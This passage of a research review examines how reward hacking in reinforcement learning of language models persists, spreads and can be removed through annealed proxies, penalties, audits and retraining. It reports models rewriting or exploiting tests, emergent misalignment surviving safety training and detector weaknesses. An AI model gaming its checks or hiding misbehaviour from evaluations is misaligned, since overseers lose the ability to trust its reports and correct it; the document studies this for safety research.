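Most of the Olmo models' misconduct occurred in that one evaluation, so the overall score suggests a broader change than the separate results support. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models in the same way but with the exploits disabled. The Olmo 7B control also drifted slightly towards misconduct, which makes the increase in the hacking runs less certain. Before any reinforcement learning, the documents alone raised the overall score for Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B, although MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack but scored lower on misconduct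 than its controls.

Gaming can spread to similar tasks, sometimes at high rates, but training a model to game its reward doesn't reliably make it misbehave more broadly. This matters for annealing because a policy that overuses its proxy might also overuse it on similar tasks without becoming deceptive.

### How shared weights can spread or suppress a trick

*Wrong the Same Way* explains how training on one task can make a wrong answer more or less likely in another. The experiment uses 64 multiplication problems and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters, small enough to calculate the exact probability of each of the 100 possible answers. For each problem, the checker accepts the correct answer and one wrong answer. The number of problems that accept the same wrong answer varies across runs from one to all 64, but each problem still has only one accepted wrong answer.

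The push on a wrong answer h through the shared weights is roughly

push on h ∝ sum over problems of K × π(h) × (accepted − V)

where π(h) is the probability of h on that problem, *accepted* is 1 if the checker accepts h there and 0 if it doesn't, and V is the policy's average pass rate. K measures how strongly a change on that problem carries over to the one of interest. If K and π(h) are the same everywhere, the sum is proportional to u − V, where u is the share of problems that accept h. At a pass rate of 50%, a trick that works on 80% of problems gets a positive push of 0.3, and one that works on 30% gets a negative push of 0.2. The threshold rises as the policy improves.

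At the start, wrong answers made up 12.8% of the policy's accepted answers. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%. When all problems accepted the same wrong answer, the share ended at 16%, but runs varied so much that the increase could be chance. The result was clearer for GRPO with groups of eight, where the share fell by 10 percentage points when the wrong answers differed and rose by 66 when they were the same. When every problem had its own copy of the network, the number of problems sharing a wrong answer had almost no effect.

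A dense proxy is likely to be close to the second case, because it rewards the same kind of step in nearly every training task. All of these tasks would push a habit such as repeated inspection in the same direction. After annealing, if the habit leads to wrong results, it no longer earns reward in any task and u falls to zero. The push becomes proportional to −V, and the shared weights spread this correction just as they spread the habit. The correction is weak if the policy rarely succeeds at any task, because V is then close to zero. It also has little effect on tasks whose gradients have little in common with those of the training tasks.

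Applying this to annealing is an inference. *Wrong the Same Way* planted its wrong answers through supervised training, never changed the checker during a run, and did not test the mechanism on language models. The learning rate also affected whether a trick ended above its starting level.

### What later training removed

To test whether spillover lasts, an experiment would train a policy to game its reward, correct the reward on the same tasks, and then measure gaming on other tasks. Each of the available studies does part of this.

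Khalifa and colleagues penalized detected cheating in the arithmetic game and found less cheating in other tasks. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the cheating rate fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems. The untrained model's rate on HumanEval was 3%, so about a third of the increase remained. But the penalty applied throughout reinforcement learning, so it may mainly have prevented cheating from developing. Cheating also still earned more reward than failing, which would not be the case under an annealed terminal reward.

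MacDiarmid and colleagues trained their models further after the models had learned to hack. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), safety training based on human feedback, using chat-like prompts, removed the misconduct in chat-like evaluations. But up to 70% of the misconduct remained in some *agentic* evaluations, where the model carries out tasks instead of just answering. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment.

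The 70% figure is a maximum, measured after safety training that rewarded good behaviour in conversations, not in the coding tasks where the models had learned to hack. Correcting behaviour in one context may therefore not correct it in another. The result does not establish how much misconduct would have remained after training with a correct reward on the original coding tasks.

Dubiński and colleagues studied a similar pattern without reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws, which makes it give harmful or deceptive answers to unrelated questions. Next, they fine-tuned it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest chat. They then asked it eight open questions, with and without a system prompt to format its answer as a Python string.

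After training on all 10,000 examples, the models gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, or about ten out of 2,400 answers (100 per question from each of three models). Without the prompt, the rate was about a tenth of that. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. A standard test would probably have missed the remaining misalignment, but there was very little of it.

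A rough calculation suggests that the later chat training reduced misaligned answers whether or not the prompt resembled a coding task. In earlier research that Dubiński and colleagues cite, GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, or 65% when the prompt resembled a coding task. The coding cue therefore multiplied the odds of a misaligned answer by about 7. After the chat training, it multiplied them by about 10, but the odds had fallen roughly 450-fold with the cue and 600-fold without it. The cue kept its relative effect but did little to preserve the old behaviour. The prompts in the two studies may differ, so only the rough size of these factors is meaningful.

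Dubiński and colleagues found that much more misconduct remained when they mixed harmless chat with the insecure code than when they added it afterwards. With the coding prompt, models gave misaligned answers 25% of the time when insecure code made up 90% of the mixture, and still 22% of the time when it made up only 20%. Without the prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%. By analogy, removing a proxy may reduce spillover more than keeping it and adding a correct reward alongside, though the amount of harmless data may also have differed between these experiments.

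Annealing would probably produce the reverse of the gap that MacDiarmid and colleagues found. The terminal reward applies to the same tasks in which the policy learned to game, so the correction should be strongest there. Any surviving spillover is more likely to appear in tasks outside the training mixture. An experimenter could look for it by running the gold-trained coding policy from the previous section on unfamiliar tasks that have their own loopholes.

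### The argument that an early proxy becomes a lasting goal

Some alignment researchers worry about more than leftover habits. They argue that a policy may come to pursue its proxy as a goal and keep doing so after training has moved on. Applied to an annealed reward, the argument has four premises:

1. The policy learns to pursue the proxy before it learns the intended task.
2. What it learns is a general aim that guides its behaviour in new situations, and not just a set of separate habits.
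3. Later training builds on this aim instead of replacing it.
4. The terminal reward doesn't expose the difference, because the policy behaves well wherever training checks it.

If all four hold, the finished policy will do its task in training and pursue the proxy elsewhere.

Models often learn the proxy first, but not always. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa and colleagues trained eight models directly with reinforcement learning, and only two learned to cheat. The others got better at the arithmetic, although cheating would have earned the same reward. Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever cheated, even after fine-tuning on examples that included cheating.

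The spillover experiments give mixed evidence on whether the policy learns a general aim. GPT-OSS 20B used unfamiliar types of exploit without being asked, which is hard to explain by memorized tricks alone. But a policy with a strong general aim should look for exploits in many kinds of task, and the experiments tested only coding problems. The uneven results on wider misconduct also fit a collection of habits better than a single goal.

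Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* questions whether a trained policy's goal is reward itself. He defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. The essay addresses policy-gradient training, where reward only determines how strongly an update reinforces the actions taken, so a policy can earn a lot of reward without representing it or having it as a goal. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer gwern, who argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

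The cheating in *Countdown-Code* doesn't settle this, because a correct expression would also have passed the test, so the model never had to choose between reward and the task. Annealing could help distinguish the two kinds of aim if the experimenter tells the policy that the proxy no longer earns reward. A reward optimizer should then stop gaming at once, without further updates, whereas a policy that values the proxy behaviour for its own sake would continue until training changed it. A sudden stop would therefore not prove that the policy had adopted the intended task as its goal.

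### Does later training build on what came first?

The premise that early aims survive is a claim about *path dependence*, which Hebbar and Hubinger define in the forum post *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. Path dependence could be high if a feature that forms early works well enough to leave no gradient toward a better one. It could be low if a sudden reorganization late in training wipes out earlier structures, or if training reaches the same solution from almost any starting point. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which is typical.

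Final models can differ between runs without their early state determining the result. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned copies of GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography, changing only the random seed. When asked their name under the same system prompt, some copies never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in up to 90% of answers. This shows that chance in training can affect a model's behavior, but not that an aim learned early outlasts a change of reward.

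More direct evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Golechha and colleagues, one Olmo run learned to hack and later stopped while hacking was still rewarded, so an early habit can fade even when the reward doesn't change. Hubinger and colleagues (2024), as cited by Dubiński and colleagues, deliberately trained models to misbehave when they saw a trigger and found that this behaviour could survive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. The fast relearning that Beigi and colleagues measured could mean that an aim survived under the correct reward, but a leftover 3% hack rate may also explain it.

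Commenters on the path-dependence post also disagree. One cites research on transfer between tasks where early training seemed to "ossify" a network. Another notes that language models of many sizes form a particular attention circuit at about the same point in training, which suggests that the details matter little. A third doubts that one answer covers all training processes. If the answer does vary, the designer of an annealed run could try to choose a process with low path dependence, at least while the proxy is still rewarded.

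High path dependence would have the benefit of making early checks more informative, since a policy found to be honest halfway through training would probably stay honest. In an annealed run, the gaming rate when the proxy reward starts to decay would be a good predictor of the final rate.

Some evidence supports the premise that training fails to expose a remaining aim. Both MacDiarmid and colleagues and Dubiński and colleagues found models that passed ordinary tests but misbehaved in other contexts. This could happen without the model deliberately hiding an aim, if it learned different behaviour for different contexts and the later training covered only some of them.

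### Planted cheating and overused proxies

Most of these experiments either taught models explicit cheating or rewarded it. Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned models on solutions that included cheats, EleutherAI trained on exploits, and Golechha and colleagues told their models how to hack. A policy that overuses a dense proxy may not do anything comparable. For example, the film-editing policy inspected too many frames, but it didn't break a rule or tamper with its judge.

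This difference probably affects how behaviour spreads. Dubiński and colleagues report a hypothesis from MacDiarmid and colleagues that pre-training leads models to associate hacking with misconduct, so learning one encourages the other. A related test kept the same insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. GPT-4.1 then showed almost no misconduct on standard questions, though the rate rose to 7.1% when a question resembled the teaching requests. So the way training presents an action changes what else the model learns from it.

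Extra frame inspections have no obvious association with deceit, so a policy that learned to make them is more likely to waste effort on other tasks than to sabotage them. To test this, an experimenter could take the film-editing policies trained with a fixed proxy weight, an annealed proxy weight and only the outcome reward, give them an unrelated research task, and compare their tool calls and repeated searches. If the annealed policy still makes more unnecessary calls than the outcome-only policy, the habit has spread to another task and outlasted its reward.

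## Which schedules and corrections leave the least gaming behind?

A designer who wants a dense proxy to speed up training without leaving a lasting gaming habit can choose a proxy that gives no reward for going round in circles, withdraw the proxy before gaming takes over, or correct the policy afterwards. Acting early leaves less to unlearn, but the designer must foresee how the proxy will fail.

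### A proxy that takes its bonus back

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced *potential-based shaping* in 1999. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising it is, and rewards changes in that number:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount factor. Suppose Φ is minus the distance to the goal and γ = 1. Moving from distance 10 to distance 8 earns +2 and moving back earns −2, so a lap earns nothing. A bonus given only for approaching the goal would add +2 on every lap, which is what the circling bicycle exploited. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar case, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate.

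Over an episode of N steps, the potentials in between cancel and the discounted total is

γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The policy can't affect Φ(s₀), but it can affect where the episode ends, so it could still gain reward by stopping in a high-potential state without finishing the task. Forbes and colleagues describe a fix by Grzes (2017), which sets the potential to zero at the last step. The total shaping reward is then the same for every episode from the same start.

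Shaping that is ended correctly has no effect in basic GRPO. All attempts in a group start from the same prompt, so with γ = 1 the shaping adds the same constant to each reward, and subtracting the group mean removes it. Such shaping can only help a learner that gives credit to individual steps, for example through a value network. If the designer leaves out the correction at the end of the episode, the shaping does affect GRPO, but it rewards attempts that get close to the goal and stop.

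With a proxy weight λ, the value of each action under the best policy becomes

Q_λ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λΦ(s)

If two actions are worth 5 and 4 in a situation where Φ = −10, their values are 15 and 14 at λ = 1, 10 and 9 at λ = 0.5, and 5 and 4 at λ = 0. The better action stays better throughout, so annealing doesn't change the optimal policy. But a value network has to fit new targets as λ falls, lowering its estimates by 10 here and by other amounts elsewhere, so it is simpler to keep λ fixed.

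The guarantee covers the optimal policy, not the speed of learning. Forbes and colleagues cite a proof that this kind of shaping is equivalent to choosing starting values, so a misleading potential can still slow learning, as a bad first guess would. The designer also needs a proxy that scores situations. The film-editing judge scored what each turn contributed, which isn't a difference between two potentials. Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses into potential-based form, provided the bonuses don't depend on future actions. In two small grid environments, the converted bonuses kept the agent from settling on a suboptimal policy. The agents trained with the converted bonus from the start, so this is evidence of prevention, not of correcting a policy already learned.

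### When should the decay begin?

In the two-action model, each step at full proxy weight takes (g − d)/d steps to undo, which favours an early decay. The film-editing run is consistent with this, because its decay began before the outcome reward of the fixed-weight run started to fall. But the run tested only one decay window, so it can't show whether an earlier or later start would have worked better.

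Withdrawing the proxy too early is also harmful if the policy can't yet earn the terminal reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* gives indirect evidence. In all five seeds per model, its small models attempted problems honestly for a while, then went back to rewriting the tests for their code. To find out why, the researchers limited how many correct attempts per step could contribute to an update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, the honest period became shorter and hacking took over sooner. When the problems were easier, Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B solved fewer and still went back to hacking.

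The reward in that experiment never changed, and the hack fooled the final check. The result suggests that, under annealing, a policy with little honest success will exploit any loophole in the terminal reward once the proxy is gone. If the check is sound, the policy will probably learn very little. The decay should therefore start only once honest successes are reasonably common across the training tasks. At a success rate of 5%, 34% of groups of eight attempts contain at least one success.

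To end this window at the right time, the designer needs to notice when gaming begins to replace honest work. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that training records alone can't always reveal this. Suppose an automatic checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. The policy receives the same rewards whether the accepted answers are right or wrong, so the records look the same in both cases. An alarm based only on these records therefore can't go off more often when hacks exist than when they don't.

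An annealed run is better placed than this if its terminal reward is accurate, because the designer already has a correctness score for every attempt and can compare it with the proxy score. One possible signal is the correlation between the two scores within each group. In the earlier example of four attempts scored by GRPO, the correlation is −0.33. A designer could begin the decay when the average correlation over many groups falls to zero, because the proxy then no longer favours the attempts that succeed. This rule follows from how GRPO compares attempts, but it still needs to be tested in an experiment.

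Signals from inside the model are another possibility. *From Rebound to Remedy* derives a "shortcut" direction from pairs of sentences that differ in whether the speaker takes an illegitimate shortcut, and measures how far the model's activations point in that direction. This score ranked a hacked attempt above an unhacked one 97% of the time, compared with 51% to 57% for directions for verbosity, formality or code style. But the score rose with the hacking rate, so it is better at detecting hacking than predicting it. The question-based probe in the re-exposure experiment gave earlier warning but requires a collection of known hacks.

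### Remove the reward, or punish the habit?

Once a policy games, setting λ to zero leaves honesty with a lead of d, its advantage in terminal reward. A penalty c on gaming raises that lead to d + c. In the two-action model, the recovery time is then

steps to even odds = accumulated deficit / (d + c)

After 1,000 steps of proxy reward with g = 1 and d = 0.5, a penalty of 0.5 shortens recovery from 1,000 steps to 500. With d = 0.01, the same penalty shortens recovery from 99,000 steps to about 1,900. Penalties are therefore most useful against residue and very slow lags. They don't help with lock-in caused by a lack of honest attempts, because every attempt in an all-gamed group receives the same penalty.

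Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR3*, compared removal and punishment on Llama-2-7B policies that had already learned to hack. These policies had been trained on learned reward models, which score whole responses. The researchers compared each policy's answers with those of the model before training to reconstruct the reward the policy seemed to follow. They split this reward into features and flagged the ones that were unusually active in known hacks. They then continued training either on the remaining features alone (removal) or on those features minus a penalty for the flagged ones (punishment).

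| Measure | Hacked policy | Flagged features removed | Flagged features penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score minus true score | 1.86 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| True score | 3.52 | 4.21 | 4.38 |
| Rate of longer but worse answers | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 23.4% | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Refusals of harmful requests | 89.8% | 90.8% | 91.2% |

On the first four measures, removal alone achieved 80% to 86% of the penalty's improvement. The correct refusals in the last row didn't decrease, and Beigi and colleagues report that general capabilities stayed within 3% of the original model's. The comparison lists single values without a spread across seeds, so the smaller differences between the two methods are uncertain.

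Some of the hacking that remained after removal may come from the training setup, because both methods penalize divergence from the hacked policy. The earlier calculation for KL penalties showed that a gamed reference policy can preserve gaming even when gaming no longer increases reward. Repeating the removal run with the original model as the reference would show how much of the remaining hacking persists without a penalty that favors it.

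### Penalties that depend on a detector

A terminal reward needs no definition of gaming, but a penalty does, and its detector will make mistakes. Suppose a correct attempt and an undetected hack each earn 1, an ordinary failure earns 0, and the detector catches a share q of hacks. If detected hacks simply earn nothing, hacking is still worth 1 − q on average, which is more than failing honestly. With a penalty c, it is worth

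(1 − q) − qc

and falls below an honest failure only if c exceeds (1 − q)/q. That threshold is 0.11 for a detector that catches 90% of hacks and 1 for one that catches half. False alarms set the price. If the detector flags 10% of correct attempts and c = 1, honest success is worth only 0.8.

The *advantage modification* in *From Rebound to Remedy* shows how much the size of the penalty matters. It compares each attempt's shortcut score with the others in its group, as a number z of standard deviations above the mean, and changes the reward before GRPO computes the advantages. For attempts with z above zero, the more successful version uses

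new reward = reward × (1 − α × sigmoid(z))

A successful hack earned 3.5, and a failed program that compiled earned 0.5. Under the new reward, a hack with z = 1 earned 0.94 at α = 1, which was still better than failing, but −1.62 at α = 2. Correspondingly, Phi-4-mini's hacking rate was 84.0% at α = 1 and 24.9% at α = 2. In a version that subtracted 2z, the same hack earned 1.5 and the hacking rate was 64.8%.

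The table gives results after 200 training steps, with the hacking rate first and the share of LeetCode test problems solved honestly second. "Judge" is a penalty for any attempt that another language model classifies as exploiting the evaluator.

| Model | No penalty | Judge | Shortcut score, α = 2 | No loophole in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9% / 1.2% | 31.6% / 8.1% | 24.9% / 12.0% | 2.5% / 15.2% |
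| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9% / 1.9% | 23.6% / 4.3% | 15.1% / 5.1% | 1.9% / 6.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0% / 11.5% | – | 18.1% / 20.1% | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2% / 14.0% | – | 16.0% / 24.5% | – |

The penalty prevented most hacking and recovered much of the lost coding ability, but closing the loophole worked far better. In training without a loophole, the same penalty did little harm, changing the LeetCode score by at most 0.2 points. The results don't include a spread across seeds. According to the method description, the activations come from the last token of the prompt, but that token is the same for every attempt in a group, so the scores could differ within a group only if the activations actually came from the responses.

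*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* (ICLR 2026) compares several remedies on Qwen3-4B in two environments. In one, the model can overwrite the tests for its code, and in the other, it earns part of its reward for flattering the user in medical conversations. The remedies include penalties for detected hacks and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that the hack is acceptable, to keep it from learning to hack as a general habit. The best remedies matched the task performance of models trained without loopholes and didn't significantly increase hacking. But results varied between training runs, and imperfect detectors made the remedies less reliable.

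Both studies applied the remedy while the hack still earned reward, so they measured prevention. Removing the hack with a penalty would be harder once hacking has reached 99.9%, because most groups would contain only hacking attempts. The penalty can also push the policy towards another exploit, as Ward and colleagues found in their arithmetic task.

### Honest examples and outside checks

A penalty discourages gaming without showing the policy what to do instead. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot to clean four dirty cells. A sensor rewarded it for every cell that didn't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug earned as much reward as carrying it to the bin. Osei added potential-based shaping to help the robot find the dirt. The first agent covered two cells and carried no dirt to the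 bin, which shows that potential-based shaping doesn't fix a flawed reward.

A second agent, trained from scratch, received a penalty of 2 for covering dirt or for still carrying some at the end. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. This agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four units. Osei reports that it abandoned none, but the published totals imply that it picked up one more unit and never delivered it.

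In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the replay buffer, and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's. The penalty alone was evidently not enough to keep the agent cleaning honestly. The result comes from one layout, and the second agent trained for 800 episodes while the first trained for 500. Still, it supports the remedy for lock-in, which is to give honest examples to a policy that rarely produces its own. In *IR3*, Beigi and colleagues also fine-tuned a hacked policy on its own cleanest answers. This reduced the gap between proxy and true score to 0.71, nearly as far as removal did, but the method works only if the policy still produces some clean answers.

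*Verifier Errors in RLVR* keeps the flawed reward in place and adds occasional outside checks, called audits. The model had to replace a series of digits according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint passed the check. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen2-0.5B on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers, then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds, using five seeds.

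| Training | Correct answers on test prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted answer | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |

With GRPO alone, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, almost all of them wrong. The correction finds the change in parameters that would make the audited hacks less likely. It then removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate, and adds the rest to the ordinary update. Accepted answers are either correct or hacks, so if their total keeps growing at the same rate, fewer hacks must mean more correct answers. In a simpler test, a version that skipped the removal step at first reduced both hacks and correct answers.

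Auditing a quarter of the answers was probably enough because all the hacks copied a hint, so each audit gave information about the rest. More varied gaming may need more audits. The policy also produced many correct answers from the start, and the correction was active from the first round, so the correction didn't have to undo a long period of hacking. After annealing, an accurate terminal reward in effect audits every attempt, but outside checks would still help where gaming exploits the final checker.

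### Is it better to start again?

Returning to an earlier checkpoint avoids part of the unlearning. In the two-action model with d = 0.1, a policy with 1,000 steps of proxy training needs 9,000 steps to recover, while a copy saved at step 200 needs 1,800. Returning to that copy also loses any useful skill the policy gained after step 200, so it is worthwhile when gaming is slow to unlearn and the lost skill is quick to regain. The gaming rate alone is a poor guide for choosing a checkpoint, because in the re-exposure experiment some checkpoints that hardly hacked could already explain the exploits and quickly began using them.

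A policy trained from scratch has no gaming to unlearn, but it needs a reward that is safe to train on from the start. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, repair a flawed proxy by learning a correction for individual steps. In one of their four environments, self-driving cars were rewarded for the average speed of traffic and learned to block the on-ramp, which kept the motorway fast but left merging cars stuck. The method collects preferences between such behaviour and that of a reference policy, then mainly lowers the reward for steps that the proxy rewarded too highly. A program that knew the true reward supplied the preferences. A gamed policy is therefore useful for finding faults in a reward, even if the designer discards the policy afterwards.

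Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies from random weights on the repaired rewards, with three seeds. The new policies came close to the best achievable performance in traffic control, pandemic policy and insulin dosing. Longer training improved the pandemic policy but eventually made the insulin policy worse. A repaired reward can still have faults that only longer training exposes. The researchers recommend training a new policy for no longer than the policies used during the repair were trained.

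The retraining experiment tested only fresh policies, so it doesn't show whether the gamed ones would have recovered as well under the repaired reward. For a language model, a fresh policy would be the model as it was before the proxy phase, since discarding pre-training isn't feasible.

### Matching the remedy to the form of persistence

The film-editing run, which used the decay schedule, is the only test of these options in which a designer annealed a dense proxy. For the other options, the closest evidence is the IR3 comparison, because it tested corrections on policies that had already learned to hack.

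| Option | What it should reduce | What it may leave | Policy at the time of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | all five forms, for gaming by loops | lag from a misleading potential | not yet gaming |
| Early decay | lag and lock-in | residue | partly trained on the proxy |
| Removing the reward | lag, if honest attempts are common | residue, fast relearning | already hacking |
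| Penalty on gaming | residue and slow lag | lock-in, undetected exploits | already hacking in IR3, otherwise new to the hack |
| Honest examples | lock-in | residue in the examples | trained from scratch |
| Audits | gaming of a flawed final check | kinds of gaming the audits miss | 30% hacks at the start |
| Restart before the proxy phase | all five forms | faults in the new reward | trained from scratch |

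If a policy already games, the most useful number to check is the share of groups that contain both honest and gamed attempts. If that share is high and honest attempts clearly earn more reward, removing the proxy should be enough, and a small penalty can deal with habits that don't lower the reward. If the share is close to zero, neither removing the proxy nor adding a penalty will work quickly, and the designer should add honest examples or return to an earlier checkpoint. Before penalizing a suspected residue, the designer should check whether it is useful. The extra inspections, for example, may have been useful on some film-editing tasks.
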